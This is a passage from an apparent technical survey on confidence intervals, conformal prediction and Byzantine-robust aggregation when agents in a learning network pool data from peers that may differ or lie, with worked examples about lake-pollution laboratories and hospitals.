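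Statisticians first met this limit in a different problem, estimating an unknown curve at one point. Data from nearby points play the role of peers' data, and the curve's smoothness determines how relevant they are. In *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, Low (1997) proved that if the analyst assumes only that the curve's slope is bounded, an honest interval from *n* data points shrinks no faster than *n*^(−1/3), even when the true curve is much smoother. Halving the interval therefore takes at least eight times as much data. Low observed that even when an estimate adapts to the smoothness, the analyst may be unable to tell from the data how accurate it is.

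*An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* (Cai and Low, 2004) gives sharp lower bounds on the length of adaptive intervals, and procedures that come within a constant factor of them. *Multitask Bandit Learning Through Heterogeneous Feedback Aggregation* (2020) examines a problem very close to the laboratories', in which an agent builds an interval for one mean using extra data from a source of unknown similarity. If the agent knows that the two sources are identical, the interval can shrink with the total number of observations, but the paper shows that the agent loses this advantage when the similarity is unknown.

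Armstrong and Kolesár (2015) concluded in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models* that an analyst who lets the data choose how much to borrow from nearby points either gains almost nothing over the interval for the worst case or loses coverage somewhere. ColME's selection rule loses coverage at a gap of 2.31.

### What extra assumptions buy

To get a shorter interval, an agent has to assume something about the gaps before it sees the data. The simplest assumption is a limit on their size. Meng and Li (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Honest Inference with Heterogeneous Transfer Sources*, worked out the best way to use one. Their interval has a half-width *r* that allows for both sampling error and the largest possible bias. If every peer's level is within *d* of A's, then for the laboratories *r* is the solution of

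25*r*² + 75(*r* − *d*)² = 1.96² × 100

as long as *r* is larger than *d*. If it isn't, A should ignore its peers. The weight on each peer is proportional to its number of measurements times (*r* − *d*), so a looser limit makes the same data count for less.

| Known limit on the gap | Weight on the peers | 95% interval | Interval if the peers had unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | ±1.96 | ±0 |
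| 1 | 65% | ±2.66 | ±1 |
| 2.31 | 49% | ±3.42 | ±2.31 |
| 3 | 37% | ±3.72 | ±3 |
| 3.92 or more | 0% | ±3.92 | ±3.92 |

An agent's interval can't become narrower than the limit on how much its peers may differ from it, however much data they have. A small peer that is known to be similar can therefore be more useful than a large one that may not be. In one of Meng and Li's simulations, an agent with 1,600 observations could draw on five sources. The first two, with about 64,000 and a million observations and tight limits, cut the length of its interval by 88%. The other three were far larger, the last with about 4 billion observations, but they got no weight because their limits were too loose.

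Meng and Li also proved that no honest method can do better than this by more than a constant factor, provided that the true gaps are not right at their limits. When the gaps are at their limits, peers can be more useful. Suppose two peers with very large samples find levels of 50 and 58, and A knows that its own level is within 4 of each. Its level must then be 54, so A can work it out from its peers' data, even though the table shows peers as useless when the limit is 4.

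The intervals are also conservative. In the simulations with all sources included, they contained the true value at least 99.7% of the time instead of 95%, because they allow for every peer being wrong by the maximum amount in the same direction. They are reliable only if the assumed limit is correct. If A assumes a limit of 1 and its peers' levels are really 4 higher, its ±2.66 interval contains the true level about 52% of the time. A cannot get the limit from the data it is about to combine, so it would need other evidence, such as a study of how quickly water mixes between the bays.

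Knowing the direction of the gap can help even if its size is unknown. In Low's example, intervals can adapt to a curve's smoothness if the curve is known never to fall. Suppose A knows that its bay is upstream of the other three, so its level cannot be higher than theirs. It can set the lower end of its interval 3.92 below its own average and the upper end 2.26 above its peers' average. Each end fails at most 2.5% of the time. If all the levels are equal, the interval has an average length of 6.2, below the limit of 6.66 for an agent that knows nothing about the gaps. With unlimited data from the peers, that average would fall to 3.9. But if A's level is more than 1.7 below its peers', the interval is longer on average than one based only on A's own data. A has to choose between the two intervals in advance.

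Armstrong and Kolesár also mention a weaker guarantee, where the interval aims for the right coverage on average instead of in every case, as the hierarchical model does. A large network can then estimate the spread instead of assuming it. If 100 laboratories had averages with a sample variance of 8, the estimated spread would be 2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 2.6. Each laboratory's interval would be about ±2.79.

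That interval would contain the true level for 95% of laboratories if the levels follow a normal distribution. Coverage would be over 99% for a laboratory whose bay is at the network's average, but about 43% for one whose bay is 6 units away, three times the spread. Such a laboratory is rare. Its sample average would be unusually far from the others, but it could not be sure whether its bay or its sample was the unusual one.

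## Can each agent be promised coverage on its own cases, and not only on average?

If nine agents have 93.3% coverage and a tenth has 60%, their mixture coverage is 90%. A shared threshold produces these numbers when the model's errors are normally distributed and 2.2 times as large at the tenth agent as at the others.

The agents could raise the target for everyone. If the network misses only 1% of all cases, an agent with a tenth of the cases cannot miss more than 10% of its own. But in this example a 99% target would nearly double the length of the intervals at all ten agents, even though nine of them already have more coverage than they need.

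The tenth agent could also ignore its peers and calibrate on its own cases. Its coverage would then be right on average, but with only 50 cases it typically varies by 4 points from one calibration sample to the next. To get steadier coverage, the agent has to use its peers' scores in a way that makes them representative of its own.

### Weighting peers' cases

Each agent can be promised coverage on its own cases if the agents differ only in how common different inputs are, where inputs are the facts known about a case before its outcome. Under this condition, called *covariate shift*, cases with the same inputs have the same distribution of outcomes at every agent. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proposed weighting each calibration case's score by the *density ratio*, which is how common the case's inputs are where the prediction set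 will be used, divided by how common they are where the score came from.

Suppose hospital A predicts how long patients will stay, and 90% of its patients are over 65 and 10% are younger. A peer whose patients are split evenly between these groups supplies 100 calibration scores, 50 from each group. Scores from older patients get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and scores from younger patients get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Suppose also that the model's errors are always smaller for younger patients.

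Without weights, the threshold for 90% coverage is the 91st smallest score, the 41st smallest among the older patients' scores. It covers all new younger patients but only 41/51, or 80%, of new older ones, so coverage for A's patients is 82%.

With weights, a new older patient also counts for 1.8, so the total weight is 90 + 10 + 1.8 = 101.8. The threshold is the lowest score at which the weights add up to 90% of this total, or 91.6. The younger patients contribute 10, so A's threshold is the 46th smallest score among the older patients. This threshold covers 90% of new older patients and 91% of A's patients overall.

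In the proof for ordinary conformal prediction, each of the 101 cases is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, a case's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight. Taking the cases from the lowest score upwards until they hold at least 90% of the weight therefore gives a set that includes the new case at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds for any number of cases if the ratios are correct up to a constant factor.

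Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted prediction intervals on 1,503 measurements of the noise that aircraft wing sections make. They drew test cases so that some inputs were much more common than in the calibration data, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a target of 90%. Unweighted intervals covered 82.2% of the test cases on average, and weighted ones covered 90.8%. The weighted intervals' coverage varied more between repetitions than that of unweighted intervals does when the test and calibration data have the same distribution.

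### What weighting costs

Coverage varies more because a weighted sample carries less information. A common approximation for its effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For hospital A, the sum of the weights is 100 and the sum of their squares is 50 × 1.8² + 50 × 0.2² = 164. The effective sample size is 100²/164 = 61, so the peer's 100 cases are equivalent to about 61 of A's own. The Beta formula for achieved coverage gives a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points with 61 cases, compared with 3.0 with 100.

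The loss grows quickly as the agents' cases become less alike. If only 5 of the peer's 100 patients were over 65, each of those 5 would have a weight of 18, and the effective sample size would be 6. The weighted method would then set no limit for a new older patient, because that patient's own weight of 18 would bring the total to 118, and the weights of the peer's 100 scores would add up to only 100, short of the required 106. If the peer had no older patients, its scores would give no information about them, whatever the weights.

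### Estimating the weights over a network

Agents in a learning network have to estimate the ratios without seeing each other's inputs. With several different peers, computing the exact weights also requires summing over every possible ordering of the calibration cases, which no computer can do for even 100 cases.

*Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (Plassier, Makni and colleagues, 2023) addressed these problems for *label shift*, where some outcomes are more common at one agent than at another, but cases with the same outcome look alike everywhere. If melanoma is twice as common at one clinic as in the network's blend, that clinic gives scores from melanoma cases a weight of 2. It does not know the outcome of a new case, so it tries each possible label with that label's weight. The agents estimate the weights by counting labels in their training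 data. They avoid the sum over orderings by randomly choosing a subset of calibration cases that behaves like a single sample from the blend.

*Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity* (Plassier, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2023) handles covariate shift and keeps all the calibration cases. It treats the agents' combined data as if they came from one blended distribution, which gives a simple formula for the weights. In a simulation with a 90% coverage target, an agent had 20 calibration cases of its own and 80 from a peer with different inputs.

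| Calibration data | Average coverage | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own 20 cases | 90.3% | 6.6 points |
| All 100 cases, unweighted | 81.8% | 5.6 points |
| All 100 cases, weighted by the new formula | 91.0% | 4.9 points |

The 80 extra cases made coverage steadier, and the agent could get the right average without them.

In tests on images with different amounts of blur, each agent modelled its inputs with a set of normal distributions and sent the means and covariances to the others. Unweighted pooling missed the coverage target, while the weighted method met it with less variation than calibration on local data. Good weights took a lot of data. In the largest test, each agent used 50 images for calibration and another 500 to model its inputs. This may still be worthwhile because the 500 images do not need correct labels, which are often expensive.

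### Combining the peers' thresholds

*Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that these methods correct the average coverage but ignore the extra variation that weighting causes. Its own method is a weighted version of the quantile of quantiles. Agent A, for whom the prediction sets are meant, gets its threshold as follows:

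1. The agents jointly train a prediction model. For each peer, they also train a classifier to tell A's inputs from the peer's. If the classifier gives an input a probability *g* of coming from A, the input's weight is *g*/(1 − *g*).
2. Each peer computes the scores and weights of its calibration cases, and from the weights its effective sample size *m*. A's own cases all have a weight of 1.
3. The server chooses two settings, β and τ. Each agent's threshold will be the 1 − β quantile of its weighted scores, and the shared threshold will be the 1 − τ quantile of the agents' thresholds. In the second step, each agent counts in proportion to its effective sample size.
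4. To choose the settings, the server approximates the achieved coverage of each agent's threshold by a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − β)(*m* + 1) and β(*m* + 1). It draws one value per agent, takes the weighted 1 − τ quantile of these values, and repeats this 2,000 times. It keeps the settings whose average simulated coverage is lowest while still reaching 90%.
5. When A has a new case, the peers compute their thresholds using that case's weight, and the server combines them into one threshold for A.

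The Beta distribution has the same form as in ordinary conformal prediction, but uses the effective sample size in place of the number of cases. For calibration-conditional coverage, the server instead looks for settings that make at least 90% of the simulated values reach the target.

This guarantee is weaker than that of Tibshirani and colleagues, because the proof holds only in the limit of large calibration samples and assumes exact density ratios. The method also needs messages for every new case. In a version that needs less communication, each peer sends a single threshold in advance, but average coverage fell below 90% on six of the nine data sets tested.

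### Steadier coverage, slightly larger sets

Vejling and colleagues tested their method with 11 agents, each with 50 training cases and 100 calibration cases, and a coverage target of 90%. Two of the nine data sets were simulated, six held real measurements such as bike rentals and the strength of concrete, and one held small photographs. The researchers created the differences between agents artificially, usually by making certain inputs more likely at some agents than at others. They drew 500 sets of calibration data and checked each on 500 test cases.

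The next table shows the results for concrete strength, in megapascals. The last column comes from versions of the methods designed for calibration-conditional coverage, and its target is also 90%.

| Method | Average coverage | Average distance from 90% | Average interval length | Calibration samples that gave at least 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own 100 cases | 89.7% | 2.7 points | 20.8 | 86.4% |
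| Quantile of quantiles, unweighted | 84.2% | 5.8 points | 15.1 | 7.6% |
| Pooled scores, weighted (Plassier and colleagues) | 89.9% | 1.6 points | 20.7 | 74.6% |
| Vejling and colleagues | 90.8% | 1.9 points | 21.4 | 91.0% |

The unweighted quantile of quantiles gave much shorter intervals only because they were too short for A's cases. Weighted pooling did well on average here, but its average coverage on the photographs was 85.2%. Only the new method, of the eight, had average coverage above 90% on all nine data sets (90.3% to 92.0%). It reached the calibration-conditional target on seven of them but fell short on crime rates (85.6%) and photographs (88.4%).

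The new method's prediction sets were slightly larger than those from A's own cases on every data set, by 1% to 8% where the reported figures are precise enough to tell, partly because its average coverage was higher. A gained steadier coverage from its peers. Averaged over the nine data sets, the distance from 90% coverage fell from 2.6 points with A's own cases to 2.1 with the new method. Even a perfect method would have averaged about 1.1 points, because 500 test cases measure coverage imprecisely. When the goal was calibration-conditional coverage, the new method's sets were smaller on three data sets, including concrete. An agent with few cases of its own has to be very cautious to meet that goal, so extra cases help it more.

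Calibrating on A's own cases should in theory give average coverage slightly over 90%, but measured coverage was between 89.2% and 89.8% on all nine data sets. The method used to compute the thresholds may therefore have set them slightly too low, which would make the local sets smaller than they should be.

Weighting helped only when the agents were very different. When Vejling and colleagues repeated the tests with two milder levels of difference, the unweighted quantile of quantiles kept coverage closer to 90% than their own weighted method did on all nine data sets. The unweighted method's average coverage never fell below 89%. An agent whose peers are only slightly different therefore does better without weights, but it has to know that the differences are slight.

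### Calibrating only on the agent's own cases

Peers can also help an agent without contributing calibration scores. *Personalized Federated Conformal Prediction with Localization* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses peers' data only to design a better score. For each input, the agent predicts a distribution for the size of the model's error by combining its own estimate with one that its peers have learned together. The new score is the error's rank within this distribution. An error of 10 days might be at the 95th percentile for a routine operation but at the 60th for a complicated one. The agent then applies ordinary split conformal prediction to the new scores of its own calibration cases.

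Average coverage for the agent is therefore at least 90% however poor the peers' information is, because unhelpful peers can only make the prediction sets less useful. The guarantee also doesn't require inputs and outcomes to be related in the same way everywhere. In the paper's experiments, the method kept its average coverage near 90%, while most methods that pooled calibration scores did not. Coverage for particular kinds of cases was also closer to 90% than with a score designed from local data alone, and it improved as the number of peers rose from one to seven.

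But the agent still has only its own calibration cases, and it must set some aside to design the score. In tests by Vejling and colleagues, the method's coverage was typically 3.3 to 3.6 percentage points away from 90%, further than with plain local calibration. An agent thus has to choose between steadier coverage that depends on assumptions about its peers and a guarantee that needs no such assumptions but under which coverage varies more with its own sample.

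### When the weights are wrong

If hospital A wrongly believed that 70% of its patients were over 65, when the true figure is 90%, it would weight the peer's scores by 1.4 and 0.6 instead of 1.8 and 0.2. Its threshold would be the 44th smallest score among the older patients, and coverage for its patients would be 88% instead of 91%.

The first paper by Plassier and colleagues gives a general limit on how much wrong weights can change coverage under label shift. The limit is half the sum of the absolute differences between each outcome's true share at the agent and the share that the estimated weights imply. If there are only two possible outcomes, and one has a true share of 20% but an implied share of 15%, the limit is 5 percentage points. The same calculation for hospital A's age groups gives a limit of 20 points, so the actual error can be much smaller than the limit.

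Estimating the ratios is hard when the inputs have many features, because each classifier has only limited data from which to learn how two agents differ. Vejling and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, and add that no method can avoid this risk when the shift is unknown.

The damage can be greater if the link between inputs and outcomes also differs. Suppose the weights are exactly right, but the model's errors for the same kind of patient are 1.5 times as large at hospital A as at its peers. If the errors are normally distributed, a threshold that covers 90% of such patients at the peers covers only 73% at A. Likewise, the laboratories on the lake could weight their readings by depth and water temperature, but laboratory A's intervals would still be wrong if water of the same depth and temperature were more polluted in its bay.

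A cannot detect this from inputs alone, so it needs outcomes from its own cases. A fall to 73% would be obvious in 100 new cases, but smaller drops are harder to detect. If A raised an alarm whenever its sets covered 84 or fewer of 100 cases, it would raise a false alarm 4% of the time and miss a fall to 85% coverage more than half the time.

The published tests provide little evidence about this risk. In Vejling and colleagues' experiments on the six real data sets of measurements, the agents differed only in which inputs they drew, so cases with the same inputs had the same distribution of outcomes by design. Real hospitals may also differ in equipment, treatment and record-keeping.

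### Why no agent can promise coverage for every single case

Per-agent coverage is still an average over the agent's cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Statements that are right for 95% of all patients could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. Patients would prefer *conditional coverage*, meaning 95% coverage for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

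Earlier researchers had proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions when inputs vary continuously. The argument can be put in four steps:

1. Suppose a method gives intervals of limited length for patients with a certain combination of inputs.
2. Imagine a world that differs from the real one only for patients very close to that combination, who make up one in a million. Their outcomes lie far outside the interval.
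3. A sample of 1,000 calibration cases would include such a patient only about 0.1% of the time. The method therefore almost always sees the same data in both worlds and gives the same interval.
4. In the imagined world, this interval almost always misses for those patients. A method that guarantees coverage in every possible world must therefore give intervals of infinite expected length.

Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. An agent can meet it by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall, for the same reason that the ten agents could aim for 99%. The researchers proved that no method can do substantially better if it has to meet the guarantee for every possible group of that size. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for intervals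 around the average or median outcome of people with given inputs, along with methods that offer weaker guarantees or need stronger assumptions.

*Federated Conditional Conformal Prediction via Generative Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims for conditional coverage in a network by training a model that converts each agent's data into draws from a single normal distribution. The method builds prediction sets for the converted data, then converts them back. This relies on the strong assumption that the conversion is accurate everywhere, including for rare cases. The conversion also changes the input and the outcome together, so two patients with the same inputs but different outcomes can have different inputs after conversion. Coverage for each converted input therefore does not ensure coverage for each original one. Xu and colleagues measured only average coverage and set size, since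 a finite sample cannot directly show coverage for each exact input. Average coverage was close to 90% with fairly small sets on data from hospitals, insurers, sensors, traffic and epidemics, which is at most evidence for per-agent coverage.

Coverage guarantees become practical when the agents name the groups in advance. Per-agent coverage is attainable because one agent's cases, such as all patients of hospital A, form such a group. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* allows groups that belong to one agent as well as groups that cut across agents, such as an age band, and the groups may overlap. Agents can pool scores for an age band, but scores for a group made up of one agent's cases come only from that agent.

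Agents can also limit how much coverage differs between groups without setting a coverage level for each group. *FedCF* (Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2025) raises the threshold for a label until its bounds show that groups differ in coverage by no more than a chosen amount. With *K* agents and a permitted difference of *c*, the method can give useful sets only if the network has at least 2*K*/*c* calibration cases for each combination of group and label. For 20 agents and a difference of 5 percentage points, that is 800 cases per combination, which may be spread unevenly over the agents. The bounds apply to each group across the whole network, so children at an unusual hospital can still have lower coverage than children elsewhere.

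## What can an agent still guarantee when some participants send false data?

A *Byzantine agent* is a participant that may send anything. It may be a broken sensor, a hospital with mislabelled records or an intruder, and it need not have anything to gain. Researchers usually assume the worst case, in which Byzantine agents know everyone's data and methods, work together and can tell different peers different things. A guarantee that holds in this case also holds for ordinary faults.

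Suppose laboratory D adds 8 to its average before reporting it. The mean of the four reports rises by 2, or two standard errors, so the ±1.96 interval around it contains the true level only 48% of the time. D could shift the mean by any amount by adding a large enough number.

The laboratories can protect themselves by using the median, which for four reports is the average of the middle two. If D's report is far too high, the middle two are the two highest honest reports, and the median is typically 0.85 above the true level. No false report from D can move the median further than this on average. If all four reports are honest, the median's standard error is 1.09 instead of 1, so the interval widens only from ±1.96 to ±2.14.

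| Amount D adds to its report | Coverage of mean ± 1.96 | Coverage of median ± 2.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 8 | 48% | 84% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 84% |

Coverage would fall to about 70% if D saw the other reports before sending its own, because D could then raise the median when it was too high and lower it when it was too low. To guarantee 95% coverage against any single liar, the laboratories would need an interval of about ±3.3. Laboratory A can get ±3.92 from its own measurements, so the possibility of one liar removes most of the benefit of having peers. If the laboratories knew that D was the liar, they could drop its report and use the other 75 measurements, which give ±2.26.

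### How many liars a network can tolerate

If two of the four laboratories send the same extreme value, they can move the median as far as they like. No other rule can help, because if two laboratories report 50 and two report 58, the messages don't show which pair is honest. In general, a network cannot guarantee anything useful about the honest agents' data if half of its members may be lying.

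Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that the limit is lower when honest agents' data differ. In their setting, *f* of *n* agents may lie, and a server tries to minimise the average loss of the honest ones. Two numbers describe how much the slopes of the honest agents' losses differ. *G* measures the differences that remain at the best estimate, and *B* measures how fast they grow away from it. A guarantee is possible only if

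*f*/*n* < 1/(2 + *B*²)

For the laboratories, *B* is 0 because the difference between two laboratories' slopes is the same at every estimate, so the limit is one half. In a regression where only one of two honest agents has data about the parameter, *B* is 1 and the limit is one third. If *B*² is 2 or more, one dishonest agent in four is too many.

Even below the limit, some error is unavoidable. The proof compares two situations in which the server receives identical messages. Suppose each laboratory has enough measurements that noise no longer matters, and A reports 58 while the others each report 50. If D is the liar, the honest laboratories' average level is 52.67. If A is the liar, it is 50. Any method must give the same answer in both cases, so it is off by at least 1.33 in one of them, and more measurements would not help. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic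 Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives its own lower bound on the error from two such indistinguishable problems.

The agents also have to guess how many of them are dishonest. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that guessing too high can increase the error. If a rule is built to withstand *g* dishonest agents out of *n*, but only *f* are present, its squared error can be at least *g*/(*n* − *f* − *g*) times the variance of the honest agents' values. For 20 honest agents, this factor is 0.11 if the rule allows for two dishonest agents and 0.82 if it allows for nine.

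*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that when a server picks only some agents each round, liars can be a majority in a particular round even if they are a small minority of the network. If 20 of 100 agents are liars and the server picks 10 at random per round, liars form a majority in about 0.4% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the probability that this happens at least once is 98%.

The number of agents can also mislead if some have much more data than others. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested robust rules on real medical data from networks of four and six institutions. One centre in a six-institution network held 53.4% of the skin images. A median weighted by the number of images copied that centre's model, and when the centre sent false updates, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. With an unweighted median, the same attacks lowered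 accuracy by about 11 percentage points, of which 7.5 came from losing the centre's honest data and 3.8 from the false updates.

### Networks without a server

On a graph, a liar can send a different value to each neighbour, and honest agents may have few other sources. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, studied agents that average with their neighbours. If all links have equal weight, their limit is

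2 × (liars among any honest agent's neighbours) < connectivity of the honest agents' graph

The *algebraic connectivity* used here is small when a graph splits easily into two parts. In a fully connected network it equals the number of honest agents, so the condition requires that fewer than a third of all agents are liars. Four fully connected laboratories meet this condition with one liar. In the ring, removing the liar leaves a row of three with a connectivity of 1, so the condition fails. Some graphs that violate the condition may still be safe, but no method can guarantee this from the connectivity alone.

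Gaucher and colleagues propose a practical rule that limits how far any neighbour can move an agent's value. It requires twice as much connectivity, so in a fully connected network it tolerates false data from fewer than one participant in five.

Repeated averaging brings honest agents closer together, but each round also gives the liars another chance to shift the average. For 20 fully connected agents with two liars, the squared shift is guaranteed to be at most 0.44 times the variance of the honest agents' starting values after one round, and at most 4 times that variance after any number of rounds. The honest agents may therefore end up agreeing almost perfectly on a value that is worse than what they had after one round.

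### Social learning with liars

Su and Vaidya (2016), in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, adapted social learning to networks in which up to *f* agents are Byzantine. The agents know *f* but not who the liars are. For each pair of hypotheses, an agent keeps the logarithm of the odds and updates it in every round:

1. It sends its value to its neighbours and receives theirs.
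2. It sorts the received values and discards the *f* largest and the *f* smallest.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.
4. It adds the log likelihood ratio of all the data it has observed itself since the start.

Trimming works even if the agent can't tell which neighbours are lying. If a liar's value survives step 2, at least one honest neighbour sent a value at least as high and another sent one at least as low. Every value a liar sends is therefore either discarded or within the range of the honest neighbours' values.

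Trimming also discards honest messages, so the network needs spare links. It has enough if two conditions hold after removing the liars and up to *f* other incoming links to each honest agent, whichever links are chosen. Exactly one group of mutually connected agents must receive no messages from outside the group, and its members must be able to tell all the hypotheses apart by combining their data. Four fully connected laboratories with one liar meet these conditions if any two honest laboratories can tell the hypotheses apart together. The ring fails because each of the liar's neighbours has only one honest neighbour, and removing the link from that neighbour cuts it off.

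*A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (2019) analyses a different rule. Its proof requires an agent that cannot tell two hypotheses apart to have at least 2*f* + 1 neighbours that are closer to the agents that can. At most *f* of these neighbours send false data, so at least *f* + 1 are honest.

Su and Vaidya proved that under their condition every honest agent's belief in the true hypothesis goes to 100%. But the belief is not a calibrated probability along the way, because step 4 adds the agent's entire history again every round. After 20 rounds, the first measurement has been counted 20 times.

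The effect is large even without liars or trimming. Suppose four fully connected laboratories again want to know whether the level is 50 or 52, and each takes one measurement per round. After 20 rounds, a typical laboratory gives the true level a probability of 98.5%, yet laboratories favour the wrong level 22% of the time. Applying Bayes' rule to all 80 measurements would typically give the true level a probability of 83% and would favour the wrong level 19% of the time.

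Su and Vaidya also proved how fast beliefs converge when no agent sends false data, but their argument does not extend to networks where some agents do. An honest agent in such a network is guaranteed to reach the right belief eventually, but it does not know how likely its current belief is to be right.

### Screening calibration scores

Conformal prediction has some protection against false data because its threshold is a quantile. Suppose the target coverage is 90% and a share *s* of the calibration scores are false zeros. The threshold then covers a share (0.9 − *s*)/(1 − *s*) of honest cases, which is 87.5% if a fifth of the scores are false and 83.3% if two fifths are. False scores that are too high do more damage. Once they make up a tenth of all scores, the threshold reaches them and the prediction sets become uselessly large.

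*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes screening the agents before computing the threshold. Each agent sends a histogram of its scores, and the server measures the distance between every pair of histograms. If the server expects *h* honest agents, it gives each agent a suspicion score equal to its average distance from its *h* − 1 nearest neighbours. It keeps the *h* agents with the lowest suspicion scores and uses only their data. The method requires more honest agents than agents that send false data.

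Kang and colleagues argue that a participant that sends a false histogram can barely move the threshold if the histogram resembles the honest ones, and that the server removes the participant if it doesn't. They tested the method on five data sets with 40% of participants lying and a target of 90%.

| False scores | Coverage without screening | Coverage with screening |
|---|---|---|
| Make the sets too small | 80.5% to 83.7% | 89.7% to 90.3% |
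| Make the sets too large | 100% (every label included) | 89.2% to 90.4% |
| Add random noise | 93.7% to 100% | 90.0% to 92.8% |

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Penalties for sampling noise and for differences between honest agents both reduce the minimum coverage it guarantees. With ten agents, one of which sends false data, and ten-bar histograms, the noise penalty is about 56 percentage points if each agent has 10,000 cases and 5.6 points if each has a million.

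The penalty for honest differences is the largest distance between two honest agents' score distributions, multiplied here by 1.125. Kang and colleagues state that coverage approaches the target as honest samples grow, but this penalty shrinks only if the honest samples grow relative to the liar's. If all the samples grow together, a distance of 0.1 still lowers the guaranteed coverage by about 11 percentage points.

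Lari and colleagues extended the idea to agents that send false data and also corrupt model training. Each agent sends only a random fraction of the model's parameters in each round. If the dishonest agents add random noise to their updates, sending 30% of the parameters cuts the expected energy of that noise to 30% of its full value. The server then screens the score histograms much as Kang and colleagues do, but adds up each agent's distances to the farthest agents instead of the nearest.

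In a simulation with 100 agents, 20 of which sent false scores, screening with partial sharing gave 90.0% coverage with intervals 1.76 units wide. Screening without partial sharing gave 90.1% coverage with intervals 2.04 units wide. Without protection, coverage was 87.5% when the false scores were too low, and 100% with intervals 7.77 units wide when they were too high.

Partial sharing helps less than an ordinary robust training rule. In a similar test, screening with a median of the agents' updates gave intervals 0.44 units wide, compared with 1.62 for screening with partial sharing of 20% of the parameters. Sending all the parameters was also slightly better than partial sharing (0.43 against 0.51) when dishonest agents kept their updates within the normal spread of honest ones. Partial sharing is mainly useful for reducing communication.

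Lari and colleagues proved that their screening removes all the liars and no honest agents if the honest histograms are close enough together. With 80 honest agents and 20 liars, each honest histogram must be within about 27% of the distance that separates the liars from the honest agents. Their formula requires at least 4,300 calibration cases per agent for this when histograms have 100 bars, but the simulation used 1,000. The server still identified all 20 liars, which is evidence that screening works on such data, although the proof does not guarantee it. Noise that changed the scores only slightly was harder to detect.

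### An unusual honest agent can look like a liar

The proof by Lari and colleagues assumes that honest agents would all have the same distribution of errors under an ideal model. If their distributions differ, an honest agent with unusual data can send the same message as a dishonest one. The server then can't distinguish the two agents by their messages, so it must keep both or drop both.

In the earlier example of ten agents with a shared threshold, the tenth agent has larger errors and only 60% coverage, while the other nine have 93.3%. If the server is set to allow for one agent sending false data, it will remove the tenth agent's scores. The other nine then get exactly 90% coverage, but the tenth's falls to 55%. If the tenth agent were sending false data and the server kept its scores, the only harm to the others would be intervals 11% longer than necessary.

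A rule that always removes a fixed number of agents removes honest ones whenever there are fewer liars than expected. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate the number of liars, but their estimator assumes that honest histograms vary around a common centre, so it has the same difficulty with unusual agents. Lari and colleagues tested a rule that flags any agent far from the median histogram. It found all 20 liars but also removed about one honest agent on average.

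Malkani's audit measured how much influence each hospital has on the shared model when none of them sends false data. In a network of four hospitals, unweighted robust rules gave the Swiss one, which had only 30 training patients and the most unusual updates, between 49% and 66% of an equal share of influence. In the other two networks, larger institutions tended to have the more unusual updates and lost influence. On the skin images, the median gave the largest centre 48% of an equal share, and overall accuracy was 44.3%, against 49.6% with a plain average. The audit measured accuracy rather than coverage, but a less accurate model also needs larger prediction sets.

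A robust rule can make an attack worse for some members. In the network of four hospitals, Malkani tested false updates that stayed within the normal spread of honest ones. Accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital barely changed when the hospitals' updates were combined with a plain average, but fell by 9.5 percentage points when they were combined with the median.

*Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) argues that noise added for privacy can make honest updates about rare kinds of cases overlap more with hostile ones, so a robust rule is more likely to suppress the honest updates.

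An agent can avoid the problem by using only data it knows to be honest, usually its own. Laboratory A's interval of ±3.92 from its own 25 measurements is valid whatever its peers send. For predictions, an agent can calibrate on its own cases alone, as in the method of Min and colleagues. False data from peers can then make its prediction sets larger, but cannot push average coverage below the target if the agent fixes the model and score before it looks at its calibration cases.

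## How does self-interest change what a report is worth as evidence?

A Byzantine agent may send anything, so a guarantee against it must hold for the worst possible message. A *strategic agent* chooses what to collect and report to serve its own interest. Its peers can use that interest to interpret a report, because some reports would benefit the agent only if they were true.

### Why more data does not remove the doubt

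Suppose laboratory D belongs to a factory that discharges into the lake, so D gains if the others think the level is low. D takes 20 sets of 25 measurements and sends only the set with the lowest average. Every reading is genuine, but the average is typically 3.7 units too low, and the ±3.92 interval around it contains the true level only 60% of the time. With 2,500 measurements in each set, the average would be only about 0.37 too low, but the interval would shrink to ±0.39 and would still contain the true level 60% of the time.

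Laboratory A sees one set of data and cannot tell how many others D discarded. This is the information asymmetry that Jordan describes.

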